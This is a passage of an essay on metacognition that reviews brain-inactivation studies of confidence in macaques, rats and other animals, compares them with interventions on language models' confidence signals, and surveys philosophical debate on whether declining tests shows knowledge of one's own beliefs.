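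They argue that the monkeys could easily use the signal because a simple weighted sum is enough to extract it. Using it still requires the right weights, and a monkey that receives a reward or a time-out after each choice has the feedback it would need to learn them. A language model may have had similar feedback in post-training, or none at all.

Kiani and Shadlen's recordings are stronger evidence that the monkey used a confidence signal, because fluctuations in the neurons' firing predicted what it did next even when the dots were identical. But those fluctuations might have come from another part of the brain that controlled the choice. Fetsch and colleagues went further by changing neural activity and observing the effect on bets, but they changed the sensory evidence, so choice and confidence changed together. Showing that a subject uses a separate confidence signal would require changing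 that signal while keeping the evidence for the answer the same.

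## Interventions that change confidence and leave performance intact

When Fetsch and colleagues stimulated macaques' visual cortex, choices and confidence shifted together because the stimulation changed the evidence behind both. To find out whether confidence depends on anything else, researchers have disabled other parts of the brain. If an animal then answers as accurately as before but its bets no longer track its accuracy, its confidence must depend on something beyond the process that produces its answers. Neuroscientists call this pattern a *dissociation*.

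### Two ways for confidence to change

Suppose an animal gets 75% of its trials right, and two drugs leave that figure unchanged but alter its bets:

| | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | High bets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80% | 20% | 65% |
| Drug A | 60% | 8% | 47% |
| Drug B | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Drug A makes the animal bet high less often, but its bets still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Drug B doesn't change how often the animal bets high, but it removes all metacognitive sensitivity, so the bets no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Only drug B seems to have disabled something that tracks accuracy. An experimenter who looked only at the overall rate of high bets would conclude that drug A had done so instead.

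Even drug B's effect has several possible explanations. Betting well may be harder than answering, so drowsiness or distraction would disrupt the animal's bets first. Giving macaques a second task had this effect on their uncertainty responses. The drug might also have made the animal forget the reward for each bet. And in an experiment with only a few animals, a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed.

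A *double dissociation*, in which a second intervention harms a different ability and spares the first, is more convincing. General drowsiness cannot easily explain why each intervention harms one ability and spares the other. But even a double dissociation does not show whether a disabled region computes confidence or passes on a signal from elsewhere.

### Remembered and unfamiliar pictures

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) reported a double dissociation between two kinds of confidence. Two macaques saw four pictures in a row, then had to choose a test picture if it had been in the list or a "not seen" symbol if it had not. They then placed a high or low bet on their answer, and they bet high more often when they were right. Their response times did not differ reliably between high and low bets, so they were probably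 not basing their bets on how quickly they had answered.

Brain scans showed two sites in the frontal cortex that were more active before high bets. One, in area 9, was involved when the test picture was among the first three in the list, and the other, at the front of the supplementary eye field, when it was last. The researchers then injected each site with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in nine sessions per site.

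Silencing the area 9 site made the monkeys' bets less informative for the first three pictures, but had no reliable effect on bets for the last picture or for new ones. Silencing the other site impaired only the bets on the last picture. Saline injections had neither effect. Neither drug injection reliably changed how well the monkeys recognised the pictures, and they still remembered the first and last pictures best.

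A monkey that was drowsy or had forgotten the payoffs should have bet badly on every kind of picture, so these results are much stronger evidence than a single dissociation. They suggest that the brain uses separate pathways to derive confidence from older and newer memories. The area 9 site might evaluate the memory, or it might only carry information about the memory's strength to whichever part of the brain controls betting.

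In 2018 the same group silenced the frontopolar cortex (area 10), at the very front of the brain. According to a press release from Juntendo University (2018), the monkeys' bets became less informative when the test picture was new, but not when they had seen it before. They could still tell new pictures from old ones, and saline again had no effect.

The title of Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance* (2018) is a little misleading for this result. A monkey that correctly chooses "not seen" and bets high is confident in a right answer, that the picture was absent. The researchers suggest that this may require a more thorough search of memory than recognising a familiar picture, but being confident that a picture was absent differs from knowing that one cannot answer.

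### Is a fast answer a confident answer?

Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, compared three groups of monkeys. Three monkeys had permanent lesions in part of the upper dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, including the side of area 9, three had permanent lesions in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and seven had no lesion. Each monkey touched a red cross on a screen, then a blue square, and after a delay had to choose between two red crosses, one of which was in the original position. One version of the task varied the delay from 1 to 16 seconds, and the other varied the distance between the two crosses.

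Neither lesion reduced accuracy. The monkeys had no way to bet, so the researchers used response time as a stand-in for confidence. They counted answers faster than a monkey's median as confident and slower ones as unconfident, then calculated how well this measure tracked accuracy. Only the dorsolateral group was impaired on this measure, and only in a version of the task that placed high demands on spatial memory. Three measures of sensitivity gave the same result.

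In an earlier experiment, the monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions had trouble updating the value of a rule for matching shapes and colours. So these lesions also did harm, which makes it less likely that the dorsolateral group did worse simply because its lesions were more damaging overall.

The use of response time is a more serious problem. Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020), in *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, reject the study because it infers metacognition from response time alone. Without a separate behaviour such as a bet, the result shows only that the lesion weakened the link between speed and accuracy. A lesion that made a monkey pause at random would also weaken that link, even if the monkey's confidence were unchanged.

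Healthy macaques' bets also often don't depend on how fast the animals respond, as in the 2017 experiment and the one in which Cai, Kwok and colleagues had monkeys wager time. In such cases, speed is a poor substitute for the bets.

The time-wagering experiment provides better evidence about the dorsolateral cortex because the wagers were separate from the answers. A single magnetic pulse over area 46d made the wagers less informative without reducing accuracy, and the effect depended on when in the trial the pulse came. In 2010, pulses made a macaque decline more memory tests, but they had also impaired his memory.

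Response time predicted the wagers only after the pulses over area 46d, perhaps because the monkeys relied on their own speed once they had lost a better signal. If so, an animal can lose one source of confidence without betting at random, and a modest loss of sensitivity may reflect the complete loss of one signal.

### Rats that stop waiting sensibly

The orbitofrontal lesions spared the monkeys' "confidence", but inactivating this region in rats clearly affects theirs. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) used an odour task with delayed rewards, like the one Kepecs and colleagues had used when recording from this region. Rats received water 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice and none after a wrong one. On 10% to 15% of correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to see how long the rat would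 wait.

A rat that is more confident should wait longer, and Lak and colleagues worked out by how much. If C is the rat's confidence, τ sets how quickly rewards usually arrive and κ is the average rate at which the rat could earn rewards by leaving, the best waiting time is

T = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

With τ at 1.5 seconds, as in the experiment, and an invented κ of one reward every 15 seconds, κτ is 0.1. A rat that is 90% sure should wait about 6.6 seconds, and one that is 60% sure should wait about 3.9. The ten rats in the experiment behaved much as the model predicted, with accuracy rising from near chance on trials with short waits to almost perfect on trials with long ones.

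The researchers then injected muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. The rats judged the odours as accurately as before, but their waiting times became a worse guide to whether they were right. They left sooner after right answers and stayed longer after wrong ones, so their average wait stayed about the same. The drug acted more like drug B than drug A in the earlier table. A rat that had only become impatient or expected less water would have left sooner after both right and wrong answers.

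The drug's effect also depended on where it was injected. Lak and colleagues implanted tubes in nine rats but left five out of the main analysis because some tubes had missed the target. In three of these five, the tubes lay outside the relevant part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, some of the drug probably reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and accuracy fell. The accuracy measure could therefore detect an impairment when the drug reached a region needed for the primary task.

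The rats and the lesioned monkeys differed in species, task and, above all, how the researchers measured confidence. The rats' measure, waiting, was a bet on a future reward, but the monkeys' measure, how quickly they touched a cross, was not. If the orbitofrontal cortex helps to turn confidence into an expectation of reward, inactivating it should disrupt waiting but not necessarily the link between speed and accuracy. Lak and colleagues leave open whether the region computes confidence itself, but they think it more likely receives the signal from areas that make the decision.

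Lak and colleagues also explain why an uncertainty response makes such results harder to interpret. Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, found signals of confidence in macaques' pulvinar, a part of the thalamus involved in vision. When they inactivated it with a drug, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised the stimuli as accurately as before. Lak and colleagues point out that the drug might have made the monkeys less willing to take risks or less attentive. Drug A would also increase opting out. The result would show a loss of monitoring only if the monkeys also became worse at choosing which trials to decline.

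### Ultrasound and judgements of future performance

Most of the evidence concerns judgements made after answering. In their 2020 review, Hampton and colleagues considered the inactivation studies the best available evidence on how monkeys' brains monitor memory, but called for experiments in which the monkey judges its chances of success before answering. *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition* (Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment with a perceptual task.

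On each trial, a macaque chose one of two patches of moving dots and reported whether its dots were moving left or right. A correct answer on the white patch always earned juice, but the difficulty varied because between 3% and 75% of the dots moved together. The blue patch was easy because all its dots moved together, but a correct answer earned juice with a probability of only 0.1 to 0.9, which the monkey could tell from the number of dots. If p is the monkey's chance of getting the white patch correct and r is the probability that a correct answer on the blue patch earns juice, the monkey should choose white when p > r.

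The experimenters rotated the motion by 90 degrees before the test, so the monkey couldn't work out the answer while choosing, and answering didn't compete directly with declining. Four monkeys chose the white patch more often when it was the better option, although one of them took the patch's difficulty into account only when the motion was fairly easy to see.

The share of dots moving together is a publicly observable cue, however, so the monkeys could have learned how often they were rewarded at each level of difficulty. The researchers therefore compared trials with equally difficult white patches. The monkeys were more accurate when they had turned down a good blue patch than when they had turned down a poor one. They seem to have turned down good blue patches on trials when they were more likely to succeed.

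Miyamoto and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that only the monkeys' assessment of their own likely performance on each trial can explain this. The monkeys may have been more alert on some trials, or the same motion may have looked clearer to them, as a noise of fixed length can seem longer or shorter to a rat. The researchers found no relationship between how well monkeys did in a session and how willing they generally were to choose the white patch, but alertness can also change from one trial to the next.

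Scans of three monkeys linked two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex to the two kinds of probability. In 80 sessions with three monkeys, the researchers disrupted each area with focused ultrasound, which reaches deep tissue without surgery, and compared the results with sham stimulation and stimulation of an unrelated area.

After disruption of area 45a, the monkeys no longer chose the white patch more often when its motion was easy to judge, and even tended to avoid it. After disruption of area 47/12o, the blue patch's chance of reward had less influence on their choices. Neither disruption reduced their accuracy at judging the motion. The dissociation was less clear in a simpler task with two blue patches. Disrupting area 47/12o impaired choices in that task compared with the control condition, but its effect did not differ reliably from that of disrupting area 45a.

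This is the clearest evidence that a judgement about future performance can fail while performance survives. But a reward learner could also show the main effect. The researchers found that activity in area 45a tracked the monkeys' average success at each level of difficulty better than it tracked the motion itself. Average success at a level also reflects the average reward received there, so area 45a might store learned values for different strengths of motion, and area 47/12o for numbers of dots. The monkeys' better accuracy after turning down a good blue patch is harder to explain by stored values. If disrupting area 45a removed that advantage, the case for self-monitoring would be considerably stronger.

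### Changing confidence inside a language model

Researchers can intervene in a language model far more precisely than in a brain. They can *ablate* part of the network, for example by fixing a neuron's activity at its average value, or *steer* the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They can then ask the same question again with nothing else changed.

Early work on such interventions did change confidence without changing the answer, though in a limited sense. In 2024 Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues described "entropy neurons" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have little direct effect on which token the model favours. Instead, they affect a late step that rescales the scores of all tokens. If token i has score z_i and the scores are divided by s, its probability is

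p_i = e^(z_i/s) / Σ e^(z_j/s)

Suppose four answers have scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The first answer has a probability of 71% with s = 1 and 48% with s = 2, but it is the most likely answer in both cases. Rescaling therefore can't change the accuracy of a model that always gives its most likely answer. Stolfo and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how accurately they answered questions.

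But rescaling resembles drug A. If there are two possible answers and s doubles on every question, the model becomes less confident on all the questions, but their order from most to least certain stays the same, so its metacognitive sensitivity doesn't change. To match the monkey results, ablating the neurons would have to make the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

In 2024, Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues found directions in the activations of Gemma 2 models that distinguished people, films and other things the models knew about from those they didn't. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline questions about things they knew, and steering towards "known" made them invent answers about things they didn't. The same directions affected the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name, so the intervention did not hold performance constant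 and may have made the models decline partly by making the facts harder to retrieve.

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku described a similar circuit in more detail. By default, the model declines to answer questions about a person, but a familiar name suppresses that response. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer in a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model replied that he played chess instead of declining. This is strong evidence about what controls abstention for these prompts. But the experiment could not test whether accuracy stayed the same, because questions about an invented person have no right answer.

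In other experiments at Anthropic in 2025, Jack Lindsey injected the activations for a concept, such as "bread", into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective setting. The models had no primary task with a separate accuracy score, so the experiments test whether a model can report a change in its own state, not whether it can judge its answers.

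A second experiment by Lindsey came closer to a retrospective judgement. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually answered that they had not, but they were more likely to say they had if he had injected the matching concept into their earlier activations. The reply was the same in both cases, so the intervention changed only the judgement about it. However, judging that a word was intended is different from being confident that an answer is correct, since a model can intend a wrong answer.

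In their 2026 study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues also steered a model's activations. The model abstained less often when steered towards higher confidence and more often when steered towards lower confidence. This is causal evidence that its abstentions depend on the confidence signal. However, the study defined confidence by the probabilities of the answers, so steering it can also change how strongly the model favours an answer. The experiment is therefore more like stimulating a monkey's visual cortex than like silencing area 9. A higher rate of abstention is also open to the objection that Lak and colleagues raised about the pulvinar.

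In separate work from 2026, Kumaran and other colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B produce a stated confidence. They found that information about confidence collects just after the answer, before the model states a number. Disturbing or swapping the activations there changed the stated confidence but could not change the answer's accuracy, because the answer was already written.

This is the closest a model experiment has come to the monkey dissociations, but it doesn't match them yet. In the 2017 experiment, the drug was present while the monkeys answered and while they bet, so their intact recognition showed that they could remember without the silenced site. Intervening after a model has answered cannot show that it could answer without the altered activations, because they might have been essential for finding the answer.

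A closer match would be to ablate the confidence signal from the start of the question. Suppose a model gets 70% of forced questions right and the area under its type-2 curve is 0.78. If the ablation left accuracy at 70% but reduced the area to nearly 0.5, confidence would depend on something the model doesn't need for answering. Ablating random directions of the same size, the counterpart of injecting saline, should change neither figure. For a double dissociation like the one in area 9 and the supplementary eye field, one ablation would have to impair only the model's confidence judgments about recalled facts, for example, and another would have to impair only those about arithmetic, with accuracy intact on both.

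## Differences between species and between models of different size

Researchers who silence or stimulate parts of the brain have mostly worked with macaques and rats, which had already done well in behavioural tests. Some other animals do much worse in those tests, and language models vary widely in how often and how sensibly they abstain. These differences may reflect differing abilities to monitor uncertainty, but they may also come from willingness to take risks, an unsuitable test or, in a model, post-training.

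### Macaques and capuchins

Macaques decline hard trials in many tasks, although four of the twelve in Brown's transfer experiment never learned to do so. Capuchins rarely decline them. Most of the capuchins that Beran's team tested hardly ever skipped boxes of intermediate density, even though they had easily learned to label these boxes "middle".

A guess between "sparse" and "dense" is right half the time, which may be good enough for an animal that tolerates risk. In *What are my chances?*, Beran, Perdue and Smith (2014) made guessing less attractive by having monkeys find the largest of six items on a screen. Suppose declining a trial is worth 0.3 food pellets to a monkey because it avoids a time-out. The monkey should then guess between two answers, which earns 0.5 pellets on average, but decline to guess among six, which earns only 0.17. All the macaques, including some that had never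 used an uncertainty response before, avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins now declined sometimes, but less often than the macaques.

Risk tolerance therefore probably explains part of the difference between the species, but poorer monitoring could also explain the gap that remained. Subias and colleagues describe a later experiment with a similar result. Changing the rewards led capuchins to decline more of the trials they were likely to fail, but still not many.

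Another possibility is that capuchins learn well from food but poorly from avoiding a penalty. Perdue, Church and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Potential Mechanisms Underlying the Lack of Uncertainty Monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys*, tested this with ten capuchins. The monkeys again judged boxes as sparse or dense, but no response earned food directly. Each response only set the wait before a picture-matching task in which the monkey could earn food. There was no wait after a right answer, a 30-second wait after a wrong one and a 6-second wait after declining. If p is the chance of being right, declining shortens the average wait when

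30(1 − p) > 6, or p < 0.8

At the boundary between sparse and dense, a guess led to an average wait of 15 seconds, 9 more than declining. The capuchins learned to classify the boxes, so they could learn from delays alone, but none used the uncertainty response appropriately. So they probably don't avoid this response just because it brings no food when the other two do. Risk tolerance could still explain their behavior, since a guess had an even chance of leading to no wait. Capuchins are also patient in other experiments, so an extra 9 seconds may not have bothered them much.

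Like capuchins, chimpanzees favor risky options, yet they do well in tests of metacognition. Experimenters, however, have mostly tested them in ways that don't require giving up a gamble. In one such test, chimpanzees answered on a computer and had to walk to a food dispenser before finding out whether they were right. They walked over more often after right answers. Subias and colleagues reported that capuchins also showed signs of monitoring their confidence in a similar test, though less precisely than chimpanzees. This suggests that the usual procedure, which does require giving up a gamble, underestimates capuchins' ability to monitor their confidence.

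Memory load may also contribute. Capuchins search for hidden food more sensibly when there are fewer cups. In macaques, a second task disrupts uncertainty responses more than ordinary answers. Hampton (2019) infers from this, in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, that we are likely to find metacognition only in animals with considerable capacity for controlling their own thinking. If capuchins have less of this capacity to spare than macaques, an easier version of the same task should narrow the gap between the two species.

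### Pigeons

In 1999 Inman and Shettleworth gave four pigeons a memory test in which each bird pecked a sample, waited and then had to find it among three options (Iwasaki et al., 2019). Neither this study nor a 2008 study of seven pigeons by Sutton and Shettleworth found much evidence that pigeons decline the tests they would fail.

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, combined the results of 11 studies. They calculated how much more accurate animals were on chosen tests than on forced ones, and how much more often they declined the hardest tests than the easiest. The table gives both in percentage points:

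| | Advantage on chosen tests | Rise in declining |
|---|---|---|
| Rats (5 studies) | 10.4 | 29.0 |
| Pigeons (4 studies) | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| Honeybees (1 study) | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Large-billed crows (1 study) | 1.0 | 38.0 |

Pigeons avoided hard tests as much as rats did, but their accuracy improved little as a result. Only the rats had an advantage on chosen tests that was reliably above zero. We would expect the pigeons' result from an animal that relies on a public cue, like the imaginary monkey that declined every test after a long delay.

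Qu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all four species can monitor uncertainty. They rely partly on a combined score that averages the two measures, so a large rise in how often animals decline tests can hide the lack of an advantage on chosen tests.

The difference between rats and pigeons is also uncertain. Species had no statistically reliable effect on the advantage (p = 0.136), but task type did. The advantage averaged 8.8 points in perceptual tasks and 1.8 in memory tasks. Both of Shettleworth's studies described here tested memory, whereas Crystal and Foote's rats judged the length of a noise. Pigeons might therefore look worse than rats partly because researchers gave them harder things to monitor.

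### Jays and lemurs

Results from a bird that hides food and has to find it again are more promising. Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, had seven jays watch an experimenter put their favourite food under one of two red cups. The experimenter then shuffled the cups, moving them either once or three to four times. A jay could lift one red cup, or decline by lifting a blue cup that always hid its second-favourite food. Each bird had 44 trials of each kind:

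| | Declined after one move | Declined after 3–4 moves | Right when it took a test after 3–4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Every bird except Godot declined hard tests much more often than easy ones. This change is more informative than whether a bird declined significantly more than half of the hard tests, which is why Loconsole and colleagues emphasise three of the birds. Half is an arbitrary standard because how often a jay should decline depends on how much it prefers its favourite food.

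But the number of moves is a public cue. Loconsole and colleagues argue that birds using it would have scored at chance, 50%, on the hard tests they chose to take, whereas the top three scored at least 80%. This doesn't follow, because these three may have been better at tracking the cups. Forced tests, without the blue cup, could have settled the question, but the blue cup was there on every trial. The high scores also come from only about a dozen tests per bird. And because the jays could lift any of the three cups, response competition might have led them to the blue one when neither red cup attracted them.

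There is even less evidence on lemurs. Subias and colleagues know of only one study, which used the tube task and so didn't test declining. Lemurs of three species showed no sign of looking selectively. They may not have paid attention when the experimenter hid the food, or may not have understood that they could see through the transparent tubes. Looking was also so easy that even an animal sure of the answer had little reason not to look. Subias and colleagues suggest testing lemurs with smells or sounds instead.

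### Can species differences rule out association?

Pigeons and capuchins learn from rewards, as rats and macaques do, so if declining were just another learned response, we might expect all four to learn it. Josep Call has used the mixed results across species in this way to challenge explanations that don't involve metacognition. According to Subias and colleagues, researchers who believe that only humans have metacognition reply that species may differ in cognitive style or that the methods may favour some species.

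The associative model that Jozefowiez and colleagues fitted to rats declined tests only when they made it averse to risk. The same learning process can therefore produce an animal that declines like a macaque or one that guesses like a capuchin, depending on how averse to risk it is.

With the rats' payoffs, an animal that knew its exact chance of being right would also have no reason to decline unless it was averse to risk. A species' failure to decline is therefore weak evidence against both association and metacognition, unless researchers have measured its attitude to risk separately. They could do this with gambles that don't depend on knowledge, such as a choice between one pellet for certain and an even chance of two, and then predict how often each species should decline. Hampton adds that researchers need to check whether they have studied some species more, or used tests that suit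 some species better, before they conclude that a difference is real.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

If species do differ in their ability to monitor uncertainty, evolution may explain why. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, simulated animals that each faced 100 tasks in a lifetime. Declining a task earned 1 point, success earned R points and failure earned nothing. An animal attempted a task if

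(estimated chance of success + bias) × R > 1

The simulated animals inherited a bias, which is a tendency to attempt or decline tasks whatever their difficulty. They also inherited a level of metacognition. Metacognition made their estimates more accurate, but they lost points for it because it requires brain tissue. The simulations deducted between 5 and 20 points per lifetime for perfect metacognition. Animals with more points had more offspring.

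From these payoffs we can calculate how many points an animal would gain over 100 tasks by knowing its exact chance of success each time, compared with always attempting or always declining, whichever earns more:

| Average chance of success | Reward (R) | Variation in difficulty | Gain from perfect monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | High | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | Low | 9 |
| 25% | 4 | High | 41 |
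| 25% | 4 | Low | 15 |
| 75% | 4 | High | 2 |

Monitoring is most useful when attempting and declining bring about the same reward on average but individual tasks vary, and of little use when nearly every task is worth attempting. Consistent with this, metacognition evolved in the simulations when success was highly variable, and most strongly when tasks were difficult but well rewarded, because it let animals spot the few easy ones. Watson's speculative example is an omnivore that can eat plants or hunt elusive prey.

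In Watson's model, animals with a strong bias towards attempting tasks did about as well as animals with good metacognition when the tasks were easy and well rewarded. Watson suggests that capuchins may have evolved in such conditions, which would fit their readiness to guess, but the model contains no data on how capuchins live. Watson also acknowledges that the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their chance of success. The model therefore explains when animals benefit from interpreting a noisy signal better, but not why that signal would be about the animal itself.

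### Larger, newer and differently trained models

Early results suggested that self-knowledge in language models improves with size. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues compared Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at judging whether their own answers were true.

Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration, but it largely disappeared when they rescaled the token probabilities. In that case, post-training seems to have made the model overconfident without removing most of the information its confidence gave about whether its answers were correct.

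More recent comparisons suggest that the effect of size depends on the output. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. But size did seem to matter when Cheng and colleagues offered small models a calculator or a search engine. This table shows how much more often each model used the tool on questions where it needed it than on questions where it didn't, in percentage points:

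| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B and 8B), sums | 15 | 31 |
| Qwen3 (4B and 8B), facts | 6 | 14 |
| Llama (3B and 8B), sums | −6 | 12 |
| Llama (3B and 8B), facts | 9 | 22 |

The larger model was more selective in all four comparisons. However, a larger model may fail mainly on questions that look hard, such as very long sums, which would make its failures easier to predict from the wording alone.

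Newer models did better in the Delegate Game, but we can't tell from their release dates what changed. OpenAI released o4-mini and GPT-5-mini about four months apart in 2025. They knew about the same number of answers on SimpleQA, but GPT-5-mini declined far more of the questions in its default setting. Greater knowledge can't explain this difference. It may partly reflect willingness to guess, as may the difference between capuchins and macaques. Developers can change a model's willingness to guess through post-training.

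The most capable model in a family isn't always the best at judging its own answers. When Cacioli asked models to keep or withdraw their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on average than Claude Opus 4.6, the more powerful model of the same generation. Post-training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate without changing the model's size, as it did when Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini.

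### Higher accuracy can look like better monitoring

Suppose a small model and a large one both state 90% confidence in every answer, and the small one is right 60% of the time and the large one 88%. The calibration error is 0.30 for the small model and only 0.02 for the large one, even though neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

The area under the type-2 curve can mislead in the same way. For an ideal observer on a two-choice task, raising d′ from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 69% to 84% and the area from 0.66 to 0.80, although the M-ratio stays at 1.

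Researchers can separate monitoring from accuracy by comparing M-ratios on two-choice tasks, or by choosing questions for each model so that all the models are equally accurate. The question sets should also have the same range of difficulty, because errors are easier to predict in a set that mixes trivial and impossible questions than in one where every question is of medium difficulty. The same applies to comparisons between species.

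### Where the parallel between species and models breaks down

Two sizes of the same model can make a cleaner comparison than two species. Developers often give them similar designs and train them on much the same text, and experimenters can give them identical questions and payoffs. Macaques and capuchins, by contrast, may value the same pellet differently. According to Subias and colleagues, macaques also often get extensive computerised training, while apes usually get less training and fewer trials.

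Models in one family are not independent of one another. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by removing parts of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it partly to match the token probabilities of larger models. A small model trained this way could learn to express doubt where the larger model is uncertain, even when its own knowledge differs. Comparisons between capuchins and macaques don't have this problem, because capuchins don't learn when to decline by copying macaques. Researchers could test for copying in models by checking whether the small model's abstentions match its own errors more closely than they match the larger model's errors.

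## Whether passing these tests shows knowledge of one's own beliefs

Macaques decline many of the memory tests they would fail, and some language models do much the same with questions. To conclude that they know something about their own beliefs, we need three premises:

1. The subject acts on its uncertainty, for instance by declining tests it is likely to fail.
2. A private state, such as a weak memory, guides this action.
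3. That state is about the subject's own belief or memory, and not only about the outside world.

Comparisons of chosen and forced tests provide evidence about the first premise. Transfer tests, recordings from neurons and controls for public cues provide evidence about the second. The third is much harder to test because two descriptions often fit the same signal. A monkey's internal state might mean "my memory is weak" or "this test probably won't bring food", and the monkey would decline the same tests either way.

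Philosophers call a thought about the world, such as "this box is dense", *first-order*, and a thought about a thought, such as "I'm unsure whether this box is dense", *higher-order*. Their main disagreement about animals is whether declining a test ever requires a higher-order thought.

### Risk, anxiety and curiosity

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that passing these tests doesn't show knowledge of one's own beliefs. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys make flexible decisions and aren't merely conditioned. But they argue that researchers confuse controlling a mental process with representing it. Attention, for example, controls perception, but nobody considers it metacognition.

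An early version of Carruthers's account relied on the strengths of beliefs and desires. Suppose a monkey's belief that a box is dense has a strength of 0.55, a right answer is worth 1 point and an error loses 2. Its motivation to answer "dense" is then 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35, so it declines. Its choice depends on the strength of its belief, but the monkey doesn't need a belief about that strength.

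Later versions add feelings. When people decide without reasoning in words, they imagine an action and its likely outcome, and the prospect feels good or bad. A monkey facing a box near the boundary might imagine answering "dense", expect a time-out, feel anxious and decline. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, notes that this would explain why a second task interferes with declining, since imagining an action uses working memory.

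Carruthers and Williams use curiosity to explain why some animals look into tubes before choosing. They treat it as an emotion whose content is a question, such as "where is the food?" The animal's ignorance triggers the question, but the question is about the food. Pigeons, which rarely do well in tests of metacognition, will accept less food to learn a few seconds early whether any is coming. Infants under a year old who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface, as if to check that it is solid.

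Smith's group supported its interpretation with people's reports that they declined trials because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people can infer this reason afterwards from what they did. Even someone who noticed her doubt at the time may have declined because of the doubt, not because she noticed it. This seriously weakens the reports as evidence about monkeys, though it doesn't show that noticing doubt has no effect.

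Carruthers's account also predicts how autistic people, who often have difficulty working out what others think, should perform. If judging one's own uncertainty uses the same ability, they should be worse at judging their uncertainty but still decline tests sensibly. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*. They gave autistic and non-autistic adults a task like the monkeys' and another that asked for explicit confidence judgements. According to Carruthers and Williams, the autistic group did as well as the other on the first task but worse on the second. Scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated in both groups, and skill at understanding other minds predicted only the explicit judgements.

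This is good evidence that declining a test and stating one's confidence draw on different abilities. It doesn't show that declining is first-order, because there may be two kinds of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be two kinds but see little reason to believe there are. A correlation near zero could also mean that the monkeys' task is a poor measure of differences between people.

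### Having a state and knowing that one has it

Perner's objection doesn't depend on any particular account of feelings or risk. In *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, Perner and Dienes (2012) give the example of a meeting. To predict whether a colleague will come, you need to know whether she knows about the meeting, but to go yourself, you only need to know about it, and you don't also need to know that you know about it.

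The same applies to an ape in the tube task. It reaches for the food if it knows where the food is and explores if it doesn't. Perner and Dienes ask what the ape would gain by also knowing that it doesn't know.

Transfer tests do not answer this objection. Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that an animal could decline appropriately in a new task by judging that the task is difficult. Perner suggests that this judgement may be like judging that a room is hot, which depends on the state of one's own body but is about the room.

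Experimenters can hold the test constant, so that its difficulty depends only on the subject's memory. Difficulty then varies with the subject, unlike the temperature of a room. But attractiveness, another of Perner's examples, also varies with the observer, and a judgement that someone is attractive is still about that person. So even strong evidence for the second premise doesn't settle the third.

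Subias and colleagues suggest that brain interventions offer some help with this question. Monkeys with a silenced or damaged prefrontal site could still remember, but their confidence no longer tracked their memories properly. Carruthers and Williams had argued that having a memory simply means acting one way with it and another way without it. The interventions count against this, because they show that a memory can guide an answer without properly guiding a bet. Some further process must connect the memory to the bet, although that process could be an appraisal of risk.

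### Feelings of knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that some metacognition doesn't involve thoughts about thoughts. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she calls this *procedural metacognition* and contrasts it with *conceptual metacognition*, such as the belief that one is bad at remembering names.

Her account draws on Asher Koriat's research on human memory. Suppose a woman is trying to remember an actor's name:

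1. Her search has features such as how quickly possible names come to mind and how many there are.
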